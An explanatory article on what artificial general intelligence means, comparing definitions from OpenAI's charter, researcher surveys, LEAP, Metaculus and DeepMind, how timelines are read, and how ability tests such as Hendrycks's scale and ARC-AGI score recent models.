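# Artificial general intelligence: what it means, when it is expected, and whether machines could soon outperform people at nearly every task

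## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability across a very wide range of tasks. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, which does one job or a few. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, says that AGI was long a matter of speculation but that many of the largest AI organizations now treat it as a concrete target for the next decade. People who use the term disagree about how wide the range of tasks must be and which humans the machine has to match, so they can agree on what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

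### Narrow and general AI

The chess program Stockfish plays better than any human. It searches through possible sequences of moves and scores the positions they lead to. Every part of it is built for chess, so it cannot summarize a lease or even play checkers.

A present-day general model takes requests in ordinary language and will attempt almost any task that can be expressed in text or images. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow, and others that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The same kind of model will also plan a menu or explain a tax form. But its abilities are uneven. In February 2026, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* described general models that excelled in complex settings and still failed at simple tasks such as counting objects. Researchers use the term "jagged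 profile" for abilities that are far above human level in some areas and below it in others.

The model at the center of such a system is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into a guess at what comes next. Engineers first train it to predict the next fragment of text, over trillions of fragments, while an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make each guess a little better. Predicting text well requires grammar, facts and some grasp of how arguments and computer programs work, so the network acquires these during training. In a second phase, called post-training, engineers reward the model for helpful answers and correct solutions to problems. To make an AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal over many steps, developers place the model inside an ordinary program that gives it a goal and tools, such as a web browser. The model writes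 an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or the budget runs out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, found substantial progress in agents that complete longer tasks with less human oversight.

In claims about AGI, "the AI" usually means more than a model. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend judging the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this makes the same model look more intelligent when it has better software around it, which is awkward, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

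### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-copying machines, or arms factories that ran without people, would let rival states rearm so fast that each would be tempted to strike first. By AGI he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human mind in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations," such as running a mine or planning a battle. Burnell and colleagues omit the words "industrial or military" when they quote him, which makes the definition sound more academic than it was.

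The term spread from a book that two AI researchers, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, were editing about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI," which Goertzel knew would cause trouble, since narrow AI is real too. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers "2002 or so." In an interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalled that the name "lacked a certain pizazz" but was better than the other suggestions. The obvious alternative, "strong AI," already had a meaning in philosophy, and its opposite, "weak AI," seemed needlessly rude to the builders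 of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, used the term for research that aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term. The book's definition emphasized learning and independence: an AGI would have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solve varied problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. Legg gave a simpler definition in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, describing AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can, and possibly more.

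### Four questions inside one term

Much of the confusion since then comes from treating four questions as one: how broad the ability is, how good it is, whether physical work counts, and whether the speaker means ability or actual use. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions and separates most of these questions.

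Breadth is hard to define because nobody can list everything that people do. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter once defined an agent's intelligence mathematically, as its average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting more. No computer can calculate that score exactly, and it depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. Legg told Patel that he had therefore come to see human intelligence as the natural standard. In his practical test, testers first check that the machine reaches human performance on a wide suite of cognitive tasks. They then look for ordinary tasks that people can do and the machine cannot. If they search seriously and find none, Legg would call the machine an AGI for all practical purposes.

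Morris and colleagues expect the pass mark to be very high but probably below 100%, since no single person can do everything. They grade breadth only as narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this with a scheme by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who consider how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) separates AI that can do tasks out of the box from AI that can learn to do them. A bright new hire, for example, cannot do an accountant's job on the first day but can learn to do it. A machine like that would meet a definition based on the ability to learn but not one based on existing skill.

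Definitions also differ on how good the machine must be, from as capable as an ordinary adult to as capable as the best person alive. Morris and colleagues set out five levels of performance. They rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a system can be superhuman at some tasks and still rank as only competent overall. The examples of narrow systems below are theirs, from 2023.

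| Level | Performance required | Example of narrow AI at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish |

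The word "skilled" matters because most adults cannot program, so a machine could beat the typical adult at programming and still be of no use to a software company. Morris and colleagues compare the machine only with people who have the skill, so it has to match a middling programmer. Burnell and colleagues would compare it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, which is an easier standard for any specialized trade. Genewein and colleagues place AGI at the competent level. The most demanding definition is Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's, which appears in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) and requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Forecasters who use that definition and those who use Legg's are predicting different events, even if both write "AGI."

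Most definitions of AGI leave out physical work. Morris and colleagues say that physical ability makes a system more general but that AGI does not require it, though they allow that a machine may need a body to learn some cognitive tasks. Others include physical ability. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should have to go into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. *Physical AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "physical AGI," for systems that carry their skills over to tasks, objects, tools and robot bodies beyond those they were prepared for. A system that could do all the paperwork in a hospital but could not change a bedsheet might be AGI in Legg's sense, but it would fail Wozniak's test.

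Definitions also differ on whether AGI depends on what a machine could do or on what happens when people use it. Morris and colleagues count ability alone, because laws, ethical concerns and social habits can keep a capable machine out of a job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes a definition based on measurable economy-wide impact rather than a threshold of capability. Forecast dates for such an impact should normally be later than those for ability, since businesses first have to buy the systems and reorganize around them.

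### Superintelligence and consciousness

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperforms the world's top scientists at that task but is not a superintelligence, because that is its only task. Morris and colleagues call a general system superintelligent if it outperforms every individual human. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard, requiring a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to finish perhaps ten times sooner. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because with unlimited tools they could always match the system by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

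The boundary between AGI and superintelligence will not be clear. Because current models are much better at some tasks than others, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since some of its abilities will have passed human level long before the last ones reach it.

As most researchers use the term, AGI concerns what a system can do, not whether it is conscious. This differs from "strong AI," which the philosopher John Searle used for the idea that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that his systems did not have to be "conscious." Morris and colleagues also leave out consciousness and the capacity for feeling, partly because scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine. Someone who announces an AGI is therefore not claiming that it feels anything, and showing that it feels nothing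 would not refute the announcement.

### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a related milestone will arrive. The useful ones give probabilities by year. Suppose a forecaster, Ana, gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029, a 50% chance by 2033 and a 75% chance by 2045. Her median forecast is 2033, which means she thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as it is to arrive later or never. A headline would probably misreport this as "Ana predicts AGI in 2033." She also leaves a 25% chance that it arrives after 2045 or never.

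The spacing between the dates matters too. Ana's second quarter of probability covers four years and her third covers twelve, so she thinks AGI will come fairly soon or may take a long time. Another forecaster could share her median but put nearly all the probability between 2031 and 2035, and the two would disagree sharply about whether to prepare for AGI by 2029.

Now suppose 2033 ends without AGI and Ana has learned nothing else. Half of her original probability is gone. Half of the remaining 50 points fall between 2033 and 2045, so her new median is 2045, twelve years later than before, even though her underlying view hasn't changed. A group's median forecast is the middle answer when its members' answers are put in order, and those answers can vary very widely.

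Forecasts also depend on how AGI is defined. Legg gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). He expects "full AGI," which would also cover feats such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years later.

### The claim in four steps

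Some people expect that general AI, combined with robots, could quickly outperform the best humans at nearly any task, including physical work. The argument has four steps. First, AI that reaches human level in intellectual work goes on to surpass the best humans. Second, AI takes over more and more of the research that improves AI, so progress speeds up, perhaps leading to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Third, robots controlled by such systems gain the physical skill of human workers. Fourth, factories produce these robots quickly and in large enough numbers to do most of the world's physical work. Gubrud made much of this argument in 1997. He thought reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, since a computer does not tire and its makers can copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling. He expected such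 systems to help engineer their own improvement, and he noted that a fully automated production system can, by definition, potentially reproduce itself.

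## How much work must a machine be able to do to count as AGI?

A machine counts as AGI under many definitions once it can do enough of the work that people do for a living. These definitions differ on how much work is enough, how well the machine must do it, how much it may cost and whether physical work counts. Some come close to requiring that a machine be able to outperform the best humans at nearly any task, while others could include a machine that can't do physical work.

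### OpenAI's charter

The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, contains the best-known definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements. The system must be capable across different kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing every action. A chatbot that drafts a perfect contract clause whenever a lawyer asks might meet the first requirement but fail the second.

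OpenAI's charter sets no numerical threshold. "Most" presumably means more than half, but half of all tasks is a different amount of work from half of all wages. The charter also doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform. On a plain reading, "economically valuable work" includes nursing and bricklaying. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adopts a similar definition but accepts work "at or above human level," so matching humans is enough. OpenAI uses a looser phrase in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans," which doesn't mention work.

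### Every task or every job

The largest surveys of AI researchers use much stricter definitions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report surveys from 2022 and 2023 that asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They also asked about full automation of labor, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, they told respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation was feasible, even if nobody had adopted it.

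Neither definition excludes physical work. Respondents gave dates for four occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, before they answered the question on full automation. These two definitions are therefore the closest to the claim about nearly any task, although a machine could be better than human workers in general but not better than the best of them.

HLMI and full automation are almost the same in principle, since a job consists of tasks and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Yet respondents put full automation more than sixty years later than HLMI, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mistakenly describes full automation as needing economic deployment as well as capability. The survey question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

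### LEAP's two nineties

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. Its organizers put numbers on most of what the charter leaves vague. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

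- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The first 90 sets how well the machine must perform, since a 90th-percentile accountant is better than about nine in ten accountants. The second sets how much of the work it must cover. The machine is compared with people in 2025, so the bar does not rise if accountants improve. "Every" may be the hardest part of the definition to meet, because a single occupation that machines can't do to this standard is enough to delay AGI.

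A footnote in the same document describes the bar differently, as beating "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. The best accountant in the world is much harder to outperform than one at the 90th percentile. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of LEAP's own panelists would agree that AGI exists, so the outcome depends on their opinion of whether a system meets the conditions and doesn't require a test in each occupation.

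### Metaculus's model Ferrari

Metaculus, a forecasting website, needs questions that a referee can settle, and "most economically valuable work" is hard to referee. Its question about the first "general AI system" uses four demonstrations instead. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a prediction-market site, has the full list. A single system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try hard to expose it as a machine
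- control suitable robotic hardware well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions
- average at least 90% on a set of questions from many fields of expertise
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one answer per problem.

The system also has to be unified, so four specialized programs bundled together would not qualify. It should be able to explain its answers, or identify objects while it builds the car.

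Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI that doesn't require a robot. In the early wording of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the system must pass a less demanding Turing test and score 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours. Metaculus still listed both questions as open in 2026.

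One might infer general ability from these demonstrations, though none of them is a job. The inference is weak if a developer trained the system specifically for those tasks.

### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by whether they are narrow or general and by five levels of performance, from Emerging to Superhuman. The chess program Stockfish is a Superhuman narrow system, while a chatbot that does a little of everything about as well as an unskilled person ranks near the bottom of the general systems.

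Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* counts six levels, because it includes the grid's "No AI" row, and calls the 99th-percentile level "Virtuoso" rather than Exceptional. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. But the grid doesn't list the tasks, set a number at which narrow becomes general, or give a method for measuring the skilled adults. Anyone who applies it has to decide which tasks to measure, so the performance axis is less precise than it looks. Meredith Ringel Morris, the grid's lead author, told Scientific American that choosing the right tasks was still "an active area of research."

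### The OpenAI–Microsoft contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the meaning of AGI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, had commercial rights to OpenAI's technology that would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison follows the clause through its various forms and observes that such a contract needs a more concrete definition of AGI than the charter's.

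The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Information reported this figure in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. TechCrunch summarized the article, and Willison quotes that summary. The companies had not published the agreement.

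In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods if that access had not already expired in 2030. Microsoft would have kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. The announcement did not include any criteria for the panel to apply.

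Under the current terms, dated April 27, 2026, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," according to Microsoft (2026), and Microsoft's license through 2032 is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) reported another revision in July, but the April terms had already ended exclusivity. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted by Siegler).

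### One system under every definition

Suppose a company sells an AI system called Deskhand. It does 90% of remote office tasks, and on each of them it outperforms 70% of the professionals who do that task. It works without supervision and costs a tenth as much as they do, but it cannot control a robot.

| Definition | Is Deskhand AGI? | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Depends on the share of office work | "Most economically valuable work" |
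| HLMI | No | "Every task" |
| Full automation of labor | No | Every occupation |
| LEAP | No | 90th percentile |
| Metaculus, general AI | No | The model car |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Unclear | The Atari game, among others |
| Levels of AGI | Yes, at the Competent level, if it can learn new skills | 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks |
| 2023 contract, as reported | Unclear | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit |
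| 2025 expert panel | Unclear | No published criteria |

Whether Deskhand meets the charter's definition depends on how much economically valuable work is remote office work. If the share is 40%, Deskhand outperforms people at 90% of that, or 36% of the total, which is not "most". For Deskhand to pass half, remote office work would have to make up about 56% of the total. Office jobs tend to pay better than average, so Deskhand is more likely to qualify if "most" is measured in wages than in hours. If OpenAI meant only work that people do at a computer, Deskhand qualifies easily.

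Deskhand fails LEAP's definition on quality, because its work does not beat a 90th-percentile professional's. Its lack of a robot does not matter under this definition, and it could cost fifty times as much and still be cheap enough. Even if its makers raised its quality to that standard, it could still fail, because its 90% coverage is an average over all office work. It might do 98% of a bookkeeper's tasks but only 75% of a lawyer's. LEAP's non-physical tasks also include some that nobody does remotely, such as calming a classroom.

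The number of jobs a machine can fully automate depends on how its failures are spread across those jobs. Suppose ten office jobs consist of ten tasks each, and Deskhand can do 90% of the hundred tasks. If it fails at one task in each job, it cannot fully automate any of them. If all ten failures are in one job, it can fully automate the other nine.

The profit test has little to do with what Deskhand can do. Its maker spends ten cents to have it do work that would cost a dollar if people did it. If the maker charges twenty cents, it earns ten cents in profit, and it reaches $100 billion in profit after replacing $1 trillion worth of human labor. If a rival launches an equally good system and pushes the price down to eleven cents, the maker has to replace $10 trillion worth to pass the test, even though Deskhand's abilities haven't changed.

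### Is work the right thing to count?

The case for counting work is that people can observe it and that it bears directly on jobs and wages. OpenAI's GDPval test takes a similar approach, covering economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that this is only a partial test, because it scores one-off tasks, while an employee holds a job for months. Morris defends judging systems by what they do rather than how they do it. She does not deny that how they work raises important scientific questions, but she told Scientific American that people appreciate a "very practical, empirical definition."

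One objection is that jobs keep changing. In 1800 most people farmed, so a fleet of self-driving tractors and harvesters might count as doing most of that year's economically valuable work. Automation can also make the standard harder to meet, because once a machine does a task cheaply, that task makes up a smaller share of the economy's value and the work machines still cannot do makes up a larger one.

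The natural response is to tie the criteria to a date. LEAP uses a 2025 standard of performance, though this specifies how good the professionals are more clearly than which jobs are on the list. Metaculus calls for a model kit from around 2021. But fixed criteria can still change. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question requires at least 75% in every subject as well as the 90% average. The March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* omits the 75% requirement.

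Cost limits create a different problem by mixing ability with price. A system that costs six times as much as human labor fails LEAP's test. If computing then becomes 20% cheaper, the cost falls to 4.8 times and the system passes, although its abilities haven't changed. A highly capable system that costs twice as much as human labor could meet LEAP's definition of AGI but not the definition of HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. Defenders of cost limits can answer that, without one, a company could tie up a data center for a month to complete one tax return and call the system AGI. That answer seems right for anyone who wants to know about jobs, but a forecaster who mainly wants to know what machines can do would be better off giving two dates, one for the ability and one for the price.

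The most worrying objection is that a company may gain from choosing the bar. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI would have stopped paying Microsoft once the panel verified AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to want a low bar and Microsoft a reason to want a high one. The April terms removed that incentive, but claiming AGI is still good publicity. At the launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI and left users to decide whether the model met their definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term," according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Tech Trenches counts three tests for AGI in OpenAI's history: the one in its charter, the profit threshold and Brockman's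 personal judgment.

In OpenAI's defense, the charter's definition has not changed since at least March 2019, so anyone can hold the company to it. Outsiders wrote the survey and LEAP definitions. The objection is to companies judging their own systems, so it mostly doesn't apply to a work-based definition with an independent judge. It partly applies to Metaculus, because one way to settle its general AI question is a "confident credible statement" from the system's own developers.

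Anyone defining AGI must also decide whether physical work counts. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare" and "grease a car." The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection to the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. That change looks like lowering the bar to suit the machines, but cheap intellectual work would transform much of the economy even without robots, so it deserves its own milestone. Still, a forecast under LEAP's definition does not cover when machines will be able to wire a house.

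## Can general intelligence be measured by tests of mental ability?

Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century, and some AI researchers now want to define AGI with the same kind of tests. A definition based on abilities, such as remembering a conversation or spotting a pattern, stays the same when the economy changes, unlike one based on work. But someone still has to decide which abilities count and how to combine them.

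### The abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give. The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together across people. For example, if people who remember digits well usually also remember words well, the method groups both skills under one broader ability. The theory places general intelligence, or *g*, at the top because people who do well in one broad area tend to do well in the others.

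Hendrycks and colleagues use ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score. They describe the tasks and give examples but do not supply a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand, and two graders may disagree. Their scores below, out of 10 for each area, are now out of date, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Area | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
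| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities when only some have direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
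| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
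| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for remembering anything from one day to the next. It also scored zero for avoiding made-up facts, which counts for 4 of the 10 points in memory retrieval. One sample question in that category asks about Napoleon's South African campaign, and a good answer has to point out that it never happened.

A score of 100% is harder to reach than "well-educated" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered all the areas, not someone with a college degree. They give no scores for actual people, so it is hard to tell how many graduates would reach it.

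In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model, and their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Newer models would almost certainly do better on reasoning, because that area includes puzzles like those in the ARC-AGI tests, which the best models now solve. Their score for memory storage is much harder to guess and would depend partly on what the grader counts as memory.

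### Turning ten scores into one

The 57% is a plain average, so strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. GPT-5's scores, in the order of the table, are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, which add up to 57 out of 100. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores, written as fractions (0.9, 1.0 and so on), and takes the tenth root. The nine scores above zero multiply to about 0.007, but the zero for memory storage makes the whole product zero, so the geometric mean is 0%.

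Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this problem. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants a single number that penalizes weak spots. The argument is that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, so a serious gap in one area limits the whole system. Suppose a system scores 90% in one area and 10% in another. The plain average is 50%, the geometric mean is 30%, and the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, is 18%. All three belong to one family, the generalized mean:

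M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the plain average and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula doesn't work at exactly 0, but it approaches the geometric mean there, so Fourati uses that value. As p becomes more and more negative, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Because any single choice of p would be arbitrary, the measure averages over all of them from −1 to 1:

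Coherence score = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (Fourati gives GPT-5's plain average as 58%, one point more than the published total.)

At the strict end of the range, a single zero makes the overall score zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth, which is why that paper gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% and not 0%. The result depends heavily on the replacement value, even though no memory test could distinguish a millionth from a trillionth. On the published row of scores, one millionth gives a geometric mean of 15%, one trillionth gives 4%, and a floor of 1% gives 39%.

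The measure is also very sensitive to the weakest area. Fourati raised GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% and left the others unchanged. With the published scores, this increases the plain average from 57% to 60% but more than doubles the coherence score, to about 54%. That jump is reasonable if memory is holding the whole system back. But a deaf person with full marks in the other nine areas and zero in auditory processing would have a plain average of 90% and a coherence score of about 38%, despite being able to do almost any intellectual job. The measure works only if every area on the list is essential, and hearing doesn't seem to be.

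Fourati defends the 24% figure by noting that it is much closer than 58% to the scores of two versions of GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, a hard puzzle benchmark, which were about 10% and 18%. I find this argument weak because the percentages measure different things, and the best models have since passed 95% on ARC-AGI-2.

GPT-5's zero for memory storage also depends on how abilities are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces an earlier list of 16 broad abilities by Kevin McGrew, a leading developer of the theory and a co-author of the AGI definition. That list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If GPT-5's 0 for storage and 4 for retrieval are merged into a single 2, its plain average over nine areas is 61% and its geometric mean rises from 0 to 54%, with no change in the model itself. Later versions of the theory do separate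 storage from retrieval, so there are grounds for scoring them separately.

Other researchers select different abilities from the same theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) keeps only five areas, one of them sensory and motor ability, and gives each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, credits the ability-based approach with fixing its list in advance, so that a developer cannot pass by picking the areas where its system does best. It also separates the theory, which is independent of AI, from later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests. Those decisions have much less evidence behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call their equal weights one of many possible configurations.

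### Google DeepMind's profiles

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published at Google DeepMind in March 2026 avoids the averaging problem by not producing a total. It divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking
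- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty and keep the tasks private, because a developer could train its system on published ones. An independent third party would check both the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The system's profile would then show the percentage of these adults it outperforms in each faculty.

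Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the human median in any faculty as a significant weakness. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in each. This is a stricter standard than matching an average person, since most people are below the median in something. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though even a good sample would probably miss some of the most able people.

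The framework does not seem to have been applied yet. The published profiles describe three hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say existing benchmarks are not good enough to profile real ones. They find large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests are public. They are working with academics on private replacements. A headline in Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) mentions a $200,000 hackathon for building evaluations.

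The two lists of ten only partly overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the total, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would measure it separately.

### Learning speed instead of skill

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, prefers to measure how well a system learns. In 2019 he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks," in the words of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. If Maria plays a new card game well after ten rounds and Tom needs ten thousand to reach the same skill, Maria is more intelligent by this definition. The foundation similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

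Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few colored grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared. If a person takes 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the AI gets 25%, and if it takes 100, it gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the human earns no bonus. Later levels count for more, and thinking between moves doesn't count as an action.

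The best model scored 0.37% at launch. In April, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores then improved very rapidly. The table combines the scores that ARC Prize listed in November with the standard-setup results that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December.

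| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best setup | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| People | 97% and 98% (two testers) | At least two testers solved each task | People solved every game | No separate figure |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task and that at least two of them solved it. This shows that untrained people can do the tasks, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%, so a model at 95.8% may well be ahead of most people.

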